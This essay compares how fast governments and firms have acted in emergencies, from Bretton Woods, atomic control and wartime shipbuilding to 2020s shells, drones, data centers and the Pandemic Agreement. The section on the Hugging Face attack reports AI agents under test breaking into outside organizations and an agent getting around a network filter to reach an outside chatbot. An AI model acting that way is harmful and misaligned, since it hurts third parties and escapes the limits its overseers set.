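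Fifty-three countries signed the charter of the International Trade Organization in Havana in March 1948. Truman sent it to Congress a year later, and a House committee held hearings in 1950, but neither chamber ever voted on it. Protectionists disliked the prospect of lower tariffs. Many business groups that favored freer trade also opposed the charter, because it let governments keep import quotas and other controls in so many cases. The administration gave up in December 1950, and most other countries had been waiting for the United States to go first. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed world trade instead, for 47 years.

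The same negotiators produced both agreements, so the comparison is good evidence that a single veto point can matter more than years of diplomacy. It is imperfect because the Havana charter also covered employment, investment and commodity prices, which gave opponents more to object to. Timing may also have mattered. Congress voted on Bretton Woods while the country was still fighting Japan, and Mikesell thinks the bill passed more because of party loyalty and White's success in linking it with world peace than because members believed in the economics. The appeal to world peace was less persuasive by 1950.

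### The failure of atomic control

The effort to control atomic weapons began as quickly as any of the efforts that succeeded. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. That month, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American policy. Its five expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal, wrote most of the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), dated March 16 and usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

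The advisers did not believe a ban backed by inspectors would work. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done most of the work needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what its officials meant to do next. The advisers wanted an international authority to own or run all dangerous operations, including the uranium mines, and to license the rest. Nobody else would have a legitimate reason to operate a dangerous plant, so a government that seized one would reveal its intentions. The advisers estimated that that government would need about a year to produce enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond.

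The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed no punishments for violations. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, explains that this was meant to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, reports another reason, that enforcement was considered a political question outside the report's task.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, thought a warning was not enough. He added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions. Ruling out a veto also reversed American policy. A year earlier, the United States had insisted on keeping a veto, partly so that nobody else could send its forces to war.

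Baruch presented the American plan on June 14, 1946. Control would come first, in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require every existing bomb to be destroyed within three months, and a system of control would follow.

Either order put one side at risk. If the United States disarmed first, it would have to trust that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have to show foreigners its uranium deposits and factories while the United States still had the world's only atomic weapons. Even after disarming, the Americans would know how to make more.

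The veto probably mattered less than this, though it got much of the attention. Punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the Security Council's rules were, and countries could already defend themselves without the council's permission. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that Baruch's stand let the Soviets reject the plan for the wrong reason. In 1947 the Soviets offered to let the control authority take some decisions by majority vote, and the Americans did not explore the offer. A more flexible negotiator might have learned more about what the Soviets would accept. But Gromyko had already rejected the plan both as a whole and in its parts, and in August 1945 Stalin had committed fully to building a bomb.

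On December 31, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that mistrust and conflicting interests produced several causes, any of which would have been enough. They add that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

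The alliance had weakened, but most of the other conditions that had helped at Bretton Woods were present here too. The United States was even more dominant, a small group wrote the draft in about two months, and people had seen the photographs of Hiroshima.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on future pandemics. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. To reach agreement, they had to postpone the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

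The annex was still unfinished when a ninth round of talks ended on November 13, 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the round made progress and that three more were due by March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Five years after the launch, the agreement is not yet binding on any country. Countries can't sign it until the annex is ready, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), and 60 of them must then ratify it.

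| Institution | Decision time | Build time | Scale-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg tribunal | 21 months (November 1943 to August 1945) | 3 months (to the start of the trial) | 10 months (to the verdicts) |
| Monetary Fund | 4 years (December 1941 to December 1945) | 14 months (to March 1947) | almost 12 years (to December 1958) |
| Pandemic Agreement | 5 years so far (since December 2021) | not started | not started |

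Negotiations over the annex, like those over atomic control, have stalled over who takes a risk first. A country with an outbreak would hand over samples and genetic data at once, while the vaccines would come months later, if at all. According to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic data. Developing countries then could not hold a company to its side of the bargain. Governments with large drug industries worry that registration and binding contracts would slow research.

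Having been through the same emergency doesn't help countries agree when they remember it differently. Poor countries remember waiting for vaccines that rich countries had bought up, while rich countries remember how fast their companies delivered. There is also less urgency than in 2021. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for an advocacy group, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In September 2026, one of the pandemic agreement's negotiators warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

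WHO members moved faster when they amended their existing health regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect 15 months later, because such amendments bind every member that does not object by the deadline.

### Urgency or aligned interests

Fear of another war helped the founders of the United Nations, but fear of atomic war did not produce atomic control. Suppose a government gains *G* if everyone keeps an agreement and loses *L* if a partner cheats, which happens with probability *r*. Agreeing also has a fixed political cost *C*, such as a fight in the legislature. The government should sign if

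(1 − *r*) × *G* − *r* × *L* > *C*.

If the problem becomes *u* times as serious, *G* and *L* both grow *u* times while *C* stays the same. With *G* at 10, *L* at 30 and a 10 percent chance of cheating, the left side is 6, so signing is worthwhile at any fixed cost if the problem is serious enough. With a 40 percent chance of cheating, the left side is −6, and greater urgency makes signing a worse idea. In practice, gains and losses won't grow in exact proportion, but a more destructive bomb did make both control and cheating matter more.

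Calling interests aligned whenever governments agreed would be circular, but the possible loss from cheating is a partly independent measure of alignment. Senator Robert Taft, the best-known opponent of the Monetary Fund, complained that lending to unstable countries meant "pouring money down a rat hole". If he was right, the United States stood to lose part of its $2.75 billion quota, whereas it could lose cities if a partner cheated on atomic control.

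On this evidence, interests mostly decided whether governments agreed, and urgency affected how soon. NATO's members shared a fear of the Soviet Union and signed the treaty within a year of its first outline, but they did not set up a joint military command until after the Korean War had begun. Congress might have approved the trade organization in 1945, when it was receptive to such institutions. Urgency did not produce an agreement on atomic control, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would go first.

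The UN secretary-general had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, and most countries supported working toward a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November they settled for two more years of discussion after opposition from the United States and Russia. Decisions at the talks require consensus. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without that rule, probably sooner, but it would not bind the countries building most of the weapons.

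## How fast governments and firms have moved since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created several emergencies at once. Ukraine needed weapons, its allies needed to replace the shells they were sending, and Germany needed gas from outside Russia. Ukraine's allies did not mobilize their whole economies, as countries did in the 1940s, so their programs show what institutions today can do under milder pressure. The results range from a gas terminal finished in months to a shell factory that had made nothing usable after more than three years.

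### Artillery shells

Each month in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 155-millimeter shells, the standard size for Western heavy guns. The Army planned to make 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026 it could make only 36,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), on an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general. In July an Army official confirmed that the figure had not changed, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Output therefore took about three years to double, while American military aircraft production doubled about once a year from 1940 to 1944.

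The Army had given higher figures, but it had more reason than the inspector general to report a flattering number. It claimed 40,000 shells a month when it moved its deadline to mid-2026 (Defense Daily, *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*), and an official gave Congress a figure of 56,000 in February 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

One factory forges a shell's steel body and another fills it with explosive. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the bodies to be the limiting factor.

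| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

The plants' combined output was 46,000 shell bodies, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so some later step was probably holding back production as well.

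The Army hired General Dynamics to set up the Mesquite plant in November 2022. ProPublica reports that the company could have copied the method it used at Scranton, which dates from around the Korean War, but would have had to buy the equipment piece by piece. Repkon, a Turkish company, had a production line ready to sell, but it had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel. Nobody had shown that the line could make the newer shell, but the Army ordered three anyway. The factory opened in May 2024. By August 2025, General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines and the Army had stopped work on two of the lines.

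General Groves took similar risks at Oak Ridge, but he paid for several methods of enriching uranium in case one failed. The Army relied on a single unproven process for almost a third of its target. ProPublica suggests that competitive bidding might have exposed the problem. The Army made its first award in November 2022, a month before Congress waived the bidding rules for Ukraine-related contracts, so the waiver can't explain the original choice.

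European production grew faster. The European Union could make roughly 300,000 shells a year in 2022. In February 2026 its defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said it was making more than two million, according to Censor.NET's *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*. If both figures are right, production doubled about every 18 months. Officials often quote production capacity rather than output, so the growth in output is less certain.

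In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they delivered about half by the deadline. They met a later goal of two million for 2025, according to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. *EU has failed to gather 2m shells for Ukraine for 2026* quotes her as saying that they had not yet met the 2026 goal. Deliveries are only a rough guide to production because governments also bought shells from outside the EU.

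### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine made 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Output doubled about every ten months from 2023 to 2025, slightly faster than American aircraft production in the 1940s. As with the aircraft, growth slowed as output rose. The plan to make 7 million drones in 2026 implied a doubling time of about 15 months.

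Most of these are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year. But the armed forces received only about 3 million in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Ukrainian officials have often said they can't afford everything their factories could make. By July 2026 Ukraine was claiming capacity for 10 million drones a year (TechRadar, *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*), but that figure isn't output either.

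OSW (2025), a Polish research center, reports that Ukrainian drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion because they were investing heavily and had little experience of mass production. By 2023 they were making a profit, with help from government grants, government orders and volunteer groups.

### Why drones were faster than shells

Factories, mostly in China, were already making drone motors, cameras, batteries and radios in enormous numbers for hobbyists and other civilian customers, and a small workshop can assemble them. A steel shell may be no more complex than a drone, but its body needs furnaces and heavy presses that have few other uses. A complete round also needs a fuze, a primer and propellant, which often come from different plants.

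Having a working production line seems to matter more than the complexity of the weapon. A guided rocket is much more complicated than a shell, but Lockheed Martin had been making GMLRS rockets for years, and it reached an annual rate of nearly 14,000 ahead of schedule, according to its press release *More Rockets, Faster*. The Army's new 120-millimeter tank shell was much less familiar to its maker, which delivered only 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*.

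Explosives are another constraint. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and 2024 slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, list approved suppliers in Poland, Australia and India. The Army doesn't expect to finish proving domestic production of Benite, a material that ignites propellant, until 2029, according to Inside Defense's *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain*. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €168 million to slash weapons manufacturing delays by 90%* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission was still awarding money to expand explosives and propellant production, with results due from 2027. Small drones also need explosives, but each carries far less than the roughly 11 kilograms in a modern American shell.

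Short contracts discourage companies from building expensive plants. Suppose a factory costs as much as five years' profit from its shells. A company with a one-year contract and a 70 percent chance of each renewal can expect

1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 years

of orders, so it won't build the factory. A seven-year contract would cover the cost. Drone workshops are so much cheaper that their owners could recover the cost from a few months of orders.

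The Pentagon long bought munitions one year at a time. In 2026, after a war with Iran used up much of its stock, it began signing seven-year contracts for missile interceptors. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reports that Lockheed Martin plans to raise annual capacity for one type of Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030. The agreements with suppliers guarantee minimum purchases, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD* notes that Congress still has to approve the money each year. Contract length can't explain the failure at Mesquite, because the Army paid for that factory itself.

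Armies can accept far more failures from drones than from shells. If one shell in 10,000 exploded inside the gun, an army firing 5,000 a day would lose a gun and perhaps its crew every two days. A drone that fails to take off costs a few hundred dollars, and its maker can change the design the next week. So Ukraine could learn by using drones in combat, while shell makers have to pass inspection first.

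### Germany's gas terminal

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced three days later that the country would build two. Construction at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, began in early May, and the terminal opened on December 17.

The liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal in Wilhelmshaven opened 293 days after Scholz announced it, and companies had been planning a terminal there since 2017. At the opening, Scholz claimed a world record of under 200 days from planning to commissioning, according to the Federal Chancellor of Germany's *Liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal opens in Wilhelmshaven*. His figure is closer to the 194 days that the port company needed to build the jetty, as reported in Niedersachsen Ports' *The Port Infrastructure for Germany’s First LNG Jetty is Completed*.

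Parliament helped by passing the LNG Acceleration Act in ten days, as Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals* describes. IEA's *LNG Acceleration Act (LNG-G)* explains that the law sped up approvals, contract awards and legal reviews, and let officials exempt projects from environmental impact assessments. The act took effect on June 1, nearly four weeks after construction began. It therefore doesn't explain the early start, though officials may have acted sooner because they knew it was coming.

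The engineers also had less to build because a leased ship stored the liquefied gas and turned it back into vapor. They extended an existing jetty and connected it to the gas network with 26 kilometers of pipeline, which took five months. Building an equivalent plant on land would have taken years.

Wilhelmshaven's second floating terminal began operating only in May 2025, according to COMPRESSORtech2's *Germany brings third floating LNG terminal online*. That was almost three years after the government decided on more floating terminals, and the same law was in force throughout. The second terminal is 1.5 kilometers offshore and uses newer technology, which explains some of the difference. But officials also had less reason to hurry once Germany had got through its first winter without Russian pipeline gas.

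### Data centers

AI companies have built at similar speeds without a war. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data center with 100,000 AI chips, in a little over four months. It doubled the number of chips in about three more months.

| Program | Decision time | Build time | Scale-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesquite shell plant | 9 months (February to November 2022) | unfinished after 40 months (March 2026) | not started |
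| Ukrainian drones | about 4 months (to the July 2022 purchasing program) | already in production on a small scale | about 2 years (2023 to 2025) |
| Wilhelmshaven terminal | about 10 weeks (February to May 2022) | 7 months (to December 2022) | about a month (to the first tanker) |
| Colossus | not public | a little over 4 months | about 3 months |

By September 2026 the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. xAI had bought the site 18 months earlier. Spending has also grown at a wartime pace. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned investment 77 percent above the previous year's. At that rate, their investment would double about every 15 months.

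Money has not removed the physical limits. xAI couldn't get enough power from the Memphis grid in time, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Other developers have also turned to gas. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt site in Louisiana, and Microsoft and Chevron joined a 5-gigawatt project in West Texas. But only a few companies make large turbines, and by late 2025 GE Vernova had sold most of its production through 2028. Memory chips are scarce too. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its entire 2026 output.

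A company can avoid one shortage by paying more or finding a substitute, as xAI did with its trailers. That works less well when every company wants the same turbines, because each turbine sold to one buyer makes another wait longer. Colossus therefore shows how fast one determined company can build, but not how fast the whole industry could.

### Aschenbrenner's projections for 2026

The data center record shows that the figures Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 were nearly right for the size of the largest site but too low for spending.

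| Measure | Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest AI cluster | about 1 gigawatt | 946 megawatts |
| World investment in AI in a year | about $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
| AI revenue of one large company | $100 billion a year | nearly $70 billion a year |

The investment figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Total spending was perhaps twice what he expected, but the largest site was no bigger than he expected, so the extra money must have gone into other sites or higher prices.

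The revenue figure, which is for OpenAI, is less reliable because Axios got it from unnamed sources in September 2026. Aschenbrenner was thinking of a company like Google or Microsoft, and called his extrapolation very naive. He also expected AI to use power equal to 5 percent of American electricity production, or about 24 gigawatts on average. That forecast is hard to check because companies more often announce how much power a site could draw than how much it uses.

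*Situational Awareness* assumes that the largest clusters grow about 3.2-fold (√10) each year, doubling roughly every 7 months. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis based largely on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, also finds that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every 7 months.

The harder part of his forecast, a 10-gigawatt cluster around 2028 and a 100-gigawatt one around 2030, is still to come. Berg and Ho say a large power plant takes five years. He also expected high-bandwidth memory to be comparatively easy to expand, and so far it hasn't been. His being right about the first gigawatt is weak evidence that he is right about the larger clusters, because developers could often power the first gigawatt with spare electricity.

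### The response to the attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 5 |
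| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | July 20 | 9 |
| OpenAI announces that it has paused some training | August 18 | 38 |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their investigations | August 26 | 46 |
| United States announces an AI incident channel with China | September 25 | 76 |
| Six companies sign a White House accord | September 29 | 80 |

The first two dates come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.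 The pause probably delayed the company's work by weeks rather than months.

OpenAI reacted faster to a second incident. On September 20 an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25 OpenAI had said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites, so the decision may have taken longer than five days. The company also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

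Anthropic took longer to disclose its own incidents. On July 30 it reported that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A month later it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity testing and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

Governments mostly made promises and opened investigations. The White House accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to talk again by November. That is quick for two rivals, but most of the work is still undone. A Senate inquiry into OpenAI began on September 9, and a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed a wider investigation three weeks later.

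By early October, neither Congress nor the EU had passed a binding law in response to the attack. An EU law that took effect on July 27 postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but legislators had agreed on it before the attack. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, also predates the attack and takes effect in January 2027.

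Stopping work is easier than building something, since an executive can halt a training run in an afternoon without waiting for equipment or anyone else's consent, and can restart it just as easily. A law needs votes and usually gives companies time to comply. Legislative procedure alone doesn't explain the difference in speed, though, because Germany's parliament passed its gas law in ten days. Germany's main parties agreed on what they wanted, while President Trump rejected AI guardrails in September even as OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules.

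### Lost capacity and weaker motivation

Weak motivation alone is unlikely to explain slow shell production. Ukraine has more reason to hurry than any of its allies and has built millions of drones, but it still depends on other countries for most of its shells. It could not quickly build the forges and explosives plants it lacked, and building them within reach of Russian missiles would have been dangerous.

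The United States had also lost much of its capacity to make artillery shells. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making 155-millimeter shell bodies in the country, mainly in a century-old plant. The government was partly responsible, because it had bought few shells for decades and let its suppliers close. When it urgently wanted shells in 2022, it couldn't restore the lost capacity in a month.

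The loss was specific to weapons, though, since American builders could put up a data center in months. The government also never tried as hard as it had in 1942, when it stopped car production. A similar order in 2022 would have made little sense for a country that wasn't fighting, and it would not have produced TNT. But it might have freed toolmakers and machine shops to help the Army repair Scranton's equipment or build a conventional production line alongside the Turkish ones.

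## What speed cost in waste, errors and rights

A record speed is a useful benchmark only if people would accept the same waste, errors and harm again. The flooded town could have had its filters sooner by skipping the final test, but some households might then have drunk dirty water. Emergency programs have wasted money to save time, made mistakes that slower work would have caught, and harmed people who had no say in the matter. Accepting some of these problems made the programs faster, but others happened during the same emergency without saving any time.

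### Waste

A program can plan for waste, as Warp Speed did when it paid for doses of vaccines that might fail. In 1940 the US government wanted army camps and weapons whose cost nobody could predict, so it often agreed to cover a contractor's expenses and add a fixed fee, which let work start before the price was settled. But when Senator Harry Truman toured military bases in early 1941, he found that contractors earned the same profit however inefficient they were, according to *The Truman Committee*, a Senate history page. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri he saw hundreds of men being paid to stand around, and lumber rotting in the rain and snow, HistoryNet reports.

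That March, the Senate put Truman in charge of a committee to investigate the defense program. According to Time, the committee held 432 hearings, issued 51 reports and, by some accounts, saved up to $15 billion. That would be about 5 percent of American war spending, but the figure is hard to verify because nobody knows what contractors would have charged without the hearings.

Some of the problems the committee found were not caused by haste. The Levin Center describes how the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation sold faulty steel for ships and falsified its quality reports, and how defective Curtiss-Wright engines killed student pilots. In December 1942 the Justice Department charged the Anaconda Wire and Cable Company with fraud over defective military wire, according to Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee*. Hurried inspectors may miss this kind of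 cheating, but the cheating doesn't benefit the military, which receives goods it can't rely on.

Truman's investigators worked while the factories were running, so they could reduce waste without delaying production. Their budget had reached only $50,000 by the fall of 1941.

In 2020 the government again chose to pay first and check later. It sent out about $1.2 trillion through two Small Business Administration (SBA) programs and about $900 billion in unemployment benefits. The House Committee on Small Business' *COVID 19 Pandemic Loan Fraud Staff Report* says officials took shortcuts to deliver aid quickly and hoped to recover bad payments afterward.

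Estimates of the resulting fraud differ widely. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 23-09* (2023) counts loans that look suspicious, not all of which will prove fraudulent. The SBA replied that the report significantly overestimated fraud, according to Axios' *Government watchdog estimates U.S. lost $200 billion to COVID fraud* (2023). For unemployment benefits, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* projects total fraud from a sample of payments. The Labor Department criticized this method, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The House Ways and Means Committee cites outside experts whose estimate is much higher.

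| Program | Estimated fraud | Share of payments | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business aid | over $200 billion | at least 17% | SBA Office of Inspector General |
| Small-business aid | $36 billion | about 3% | the SBA |
| Unemployment benefits | $100–135 billion | 11–15% | GAO |
| Unemployment benefits | $400 billion | about 44% | outside experts |

Efforts to recover the money mostly failed. By May 2023 the states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1 percent of GAO's estimate of the total. The government did better with the business programs, where nearly $30 billion had been seized or returned.

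Some of this fraud was probably unavoidable, because a month spent checking claims would have left honest people without money for rent. But the SBA also dropped checks that could have been done quickly. The inspector general, quoted by Banking Dive, says the agency "weakened or removed the controls" that would have kept fraudsters out. Applicants used nearly 70,000 suspect Social Security numbers to get money from the two programs, according to Good Morning America. A computer can compare a number with government records almost instantly if the agencies have arranged before the emergency to share the data.

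### Ships that cracked

In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while tied up at a dock in Portland, Oregon. The Welding Institute (TWI) in Britain reports that 970 of the 4,694 welded merchant ships in the emergency building program suffered fractures.

The official board of investigation blamed the cracks on notches and on steel that was sensitive to them. A notch is a sharp corner or flaw where stress concentrates, such as the square corner of a hatch or a gap in a weld. In cold water the steel became brittle, so a crack that started at a notch could spread quickly. A crack in a riveted ship often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded ship it can continue into the next plate because welding joins them into one piece of steel.

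According to UNC Charlotte, bad workmanship alone caused 25 percent of the 2,504 fractures recorded by August 1945, and a combination of workmanship and design caused another 20 percent. In the remaining 55 percent, the design was so poor that perfect welding would have made little difference.

Haste probably caused much of the bad welding, because the yards relied on novices with a few weeks of training. It had less to do with the choice of steel, which builders had used successfully in riveted ships. Few engineers yet understood how a large welded hull would behave in the cold, so a slower program might well have used the same steel and the same square corners, though it would have had fewer ships at sea when the first ones cracked.

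Shipyards rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks from spreading. Better steel took longer, and TWI notes that Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for ships, did not add a minimum toughness to its rules until 1957. Steelmakers then had to show that a notched sample at 0°C would absorb at least 47 joules of energy when a swinging hammer broke it.

The fractures killed few people. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* cites 25 complete fractures, eight ships lost at sea and 26 deaths. The article openly favors one of the builders, but these figures come from the board. German submarines sank far more ships than that in a typical month of 1942, so it is hard to argue that the yards should have waited for better steel.

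### The yellow fever vaccine

The American military had a better chance of avoiding its worst vaccine accident. Expecting war, it asked the Rockefeller Foundation for enough yellow fever vaccine to protect troops going to the tropics, and later decided to vaccinate all troops in case units had to move suddenly. The foundation stabilized the vaccine with human blood serum, and some donors carried hepatitis B.

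The Army admitted 49,233 soldiers to hospital with hepatitis in 1942, nearly all because of the yellow fever vaccine, and 84 died, according to *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians* (Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins, 2013). Patients stayed an average of 49 days, which kept the equivalent of two and a half divisions out of action. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* estimates that the vaccine infected another 280,000 people without anyone noticing.

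Scientists in Rio de Janeiro had found the contamination in 1940 and solved it by leaving out the serum. They failed to persuade their American colleagues to do the same, which *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* attributes to American arrogance toward a poorer country. Thomas and colleagues think a thorough search of the medical literature would have been enough to reveal the risk, since doctors had reported jaundice after vaccinations as early as 1885.

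The foundation's scientists also had a defensible reason to keep the old vaccine, since nobody had fully field-tested the serum-free one. Insisting on more tests usually protects patients, but here it kept a harmful vaccine in use.

Haste made the yellow fever vaccine accident much larger, though it didn't cause the contamination. Jaundice appeared two to five months after injection, and the Rockefeller Foundation had supplied 7 million doses by early April 1942. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people before the first cases appeared. Even so, a trial of the first few batches might have found nothing, because contamination varied so much between batches. In one tally, 98 batches caused about one case per 1,000 people, while nine caused about 55 per 1,000.

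Once soldiers fell ill, the Army acted quickly. Investigators flew to California on March 21, 1942, and the surgeon general stopped use of the foundation's vaccine on April 15.

### The swine flu campaign

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where it had infected more than 200 recruits. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Officials had to decide within weeks whether to order vaccine. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, production could not resume for several months.

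President Ford accepted a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Starting in October, health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors then began to find Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign on December 16.

*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the added risk at about ten cases per million vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases in all, a risk too small for slower testing to have found.

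The avoidable mistake in the 1976 swine flu program was to treat making the vaccine and using it as one decision. The government had good reason to hurry production, because the roosters needed to fertilize eggs for the vaccine would soon be slaughtered. But that was not a good reason to start injecting people in October, after months in which nobody had found a case outside Fort Dix. In March, one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine instead.

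Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Officials feared that if they waited for an epidemic to begin, it would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and the campaign's pace supports that concern. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken about 48 weeks. Stockpiling the vaccine until an epidemic began would therefore have protected only part of the population in time, although that part could have included the people most likely to die.

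Sencer and Millar still believe the government was right to err on the side of overreaction. Sencer is hardly neutral, since he directed the CDC during the campaign and lost his job over it. But they concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that making the campaign a presidential initiative made it harder to stop.

### Emergent's spoiled doses

Warp Speed's most expensive manufacturing failure happened at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, which made ingredients for two companies' COVID-19 vaccines. Workers let material from one vaccine contaminate the other. Warp Speed's original goal was 300 million doses, but by August 2022 the total loss had reached the equivalent of 525 million, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

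Some of this was due to haste. The Associated Press' *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that congressional investigators found inexperienced staff and high turnover had contributed to the contamination. But the government had chosen a company with a history of serious deficiencies, and a June 2020 inspection had already found its plans for preventing contamination inadequate, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021). Emergent made 135 million of the rejected doses between August 2021 and February 2022, after the first rush was over and the problem was known.

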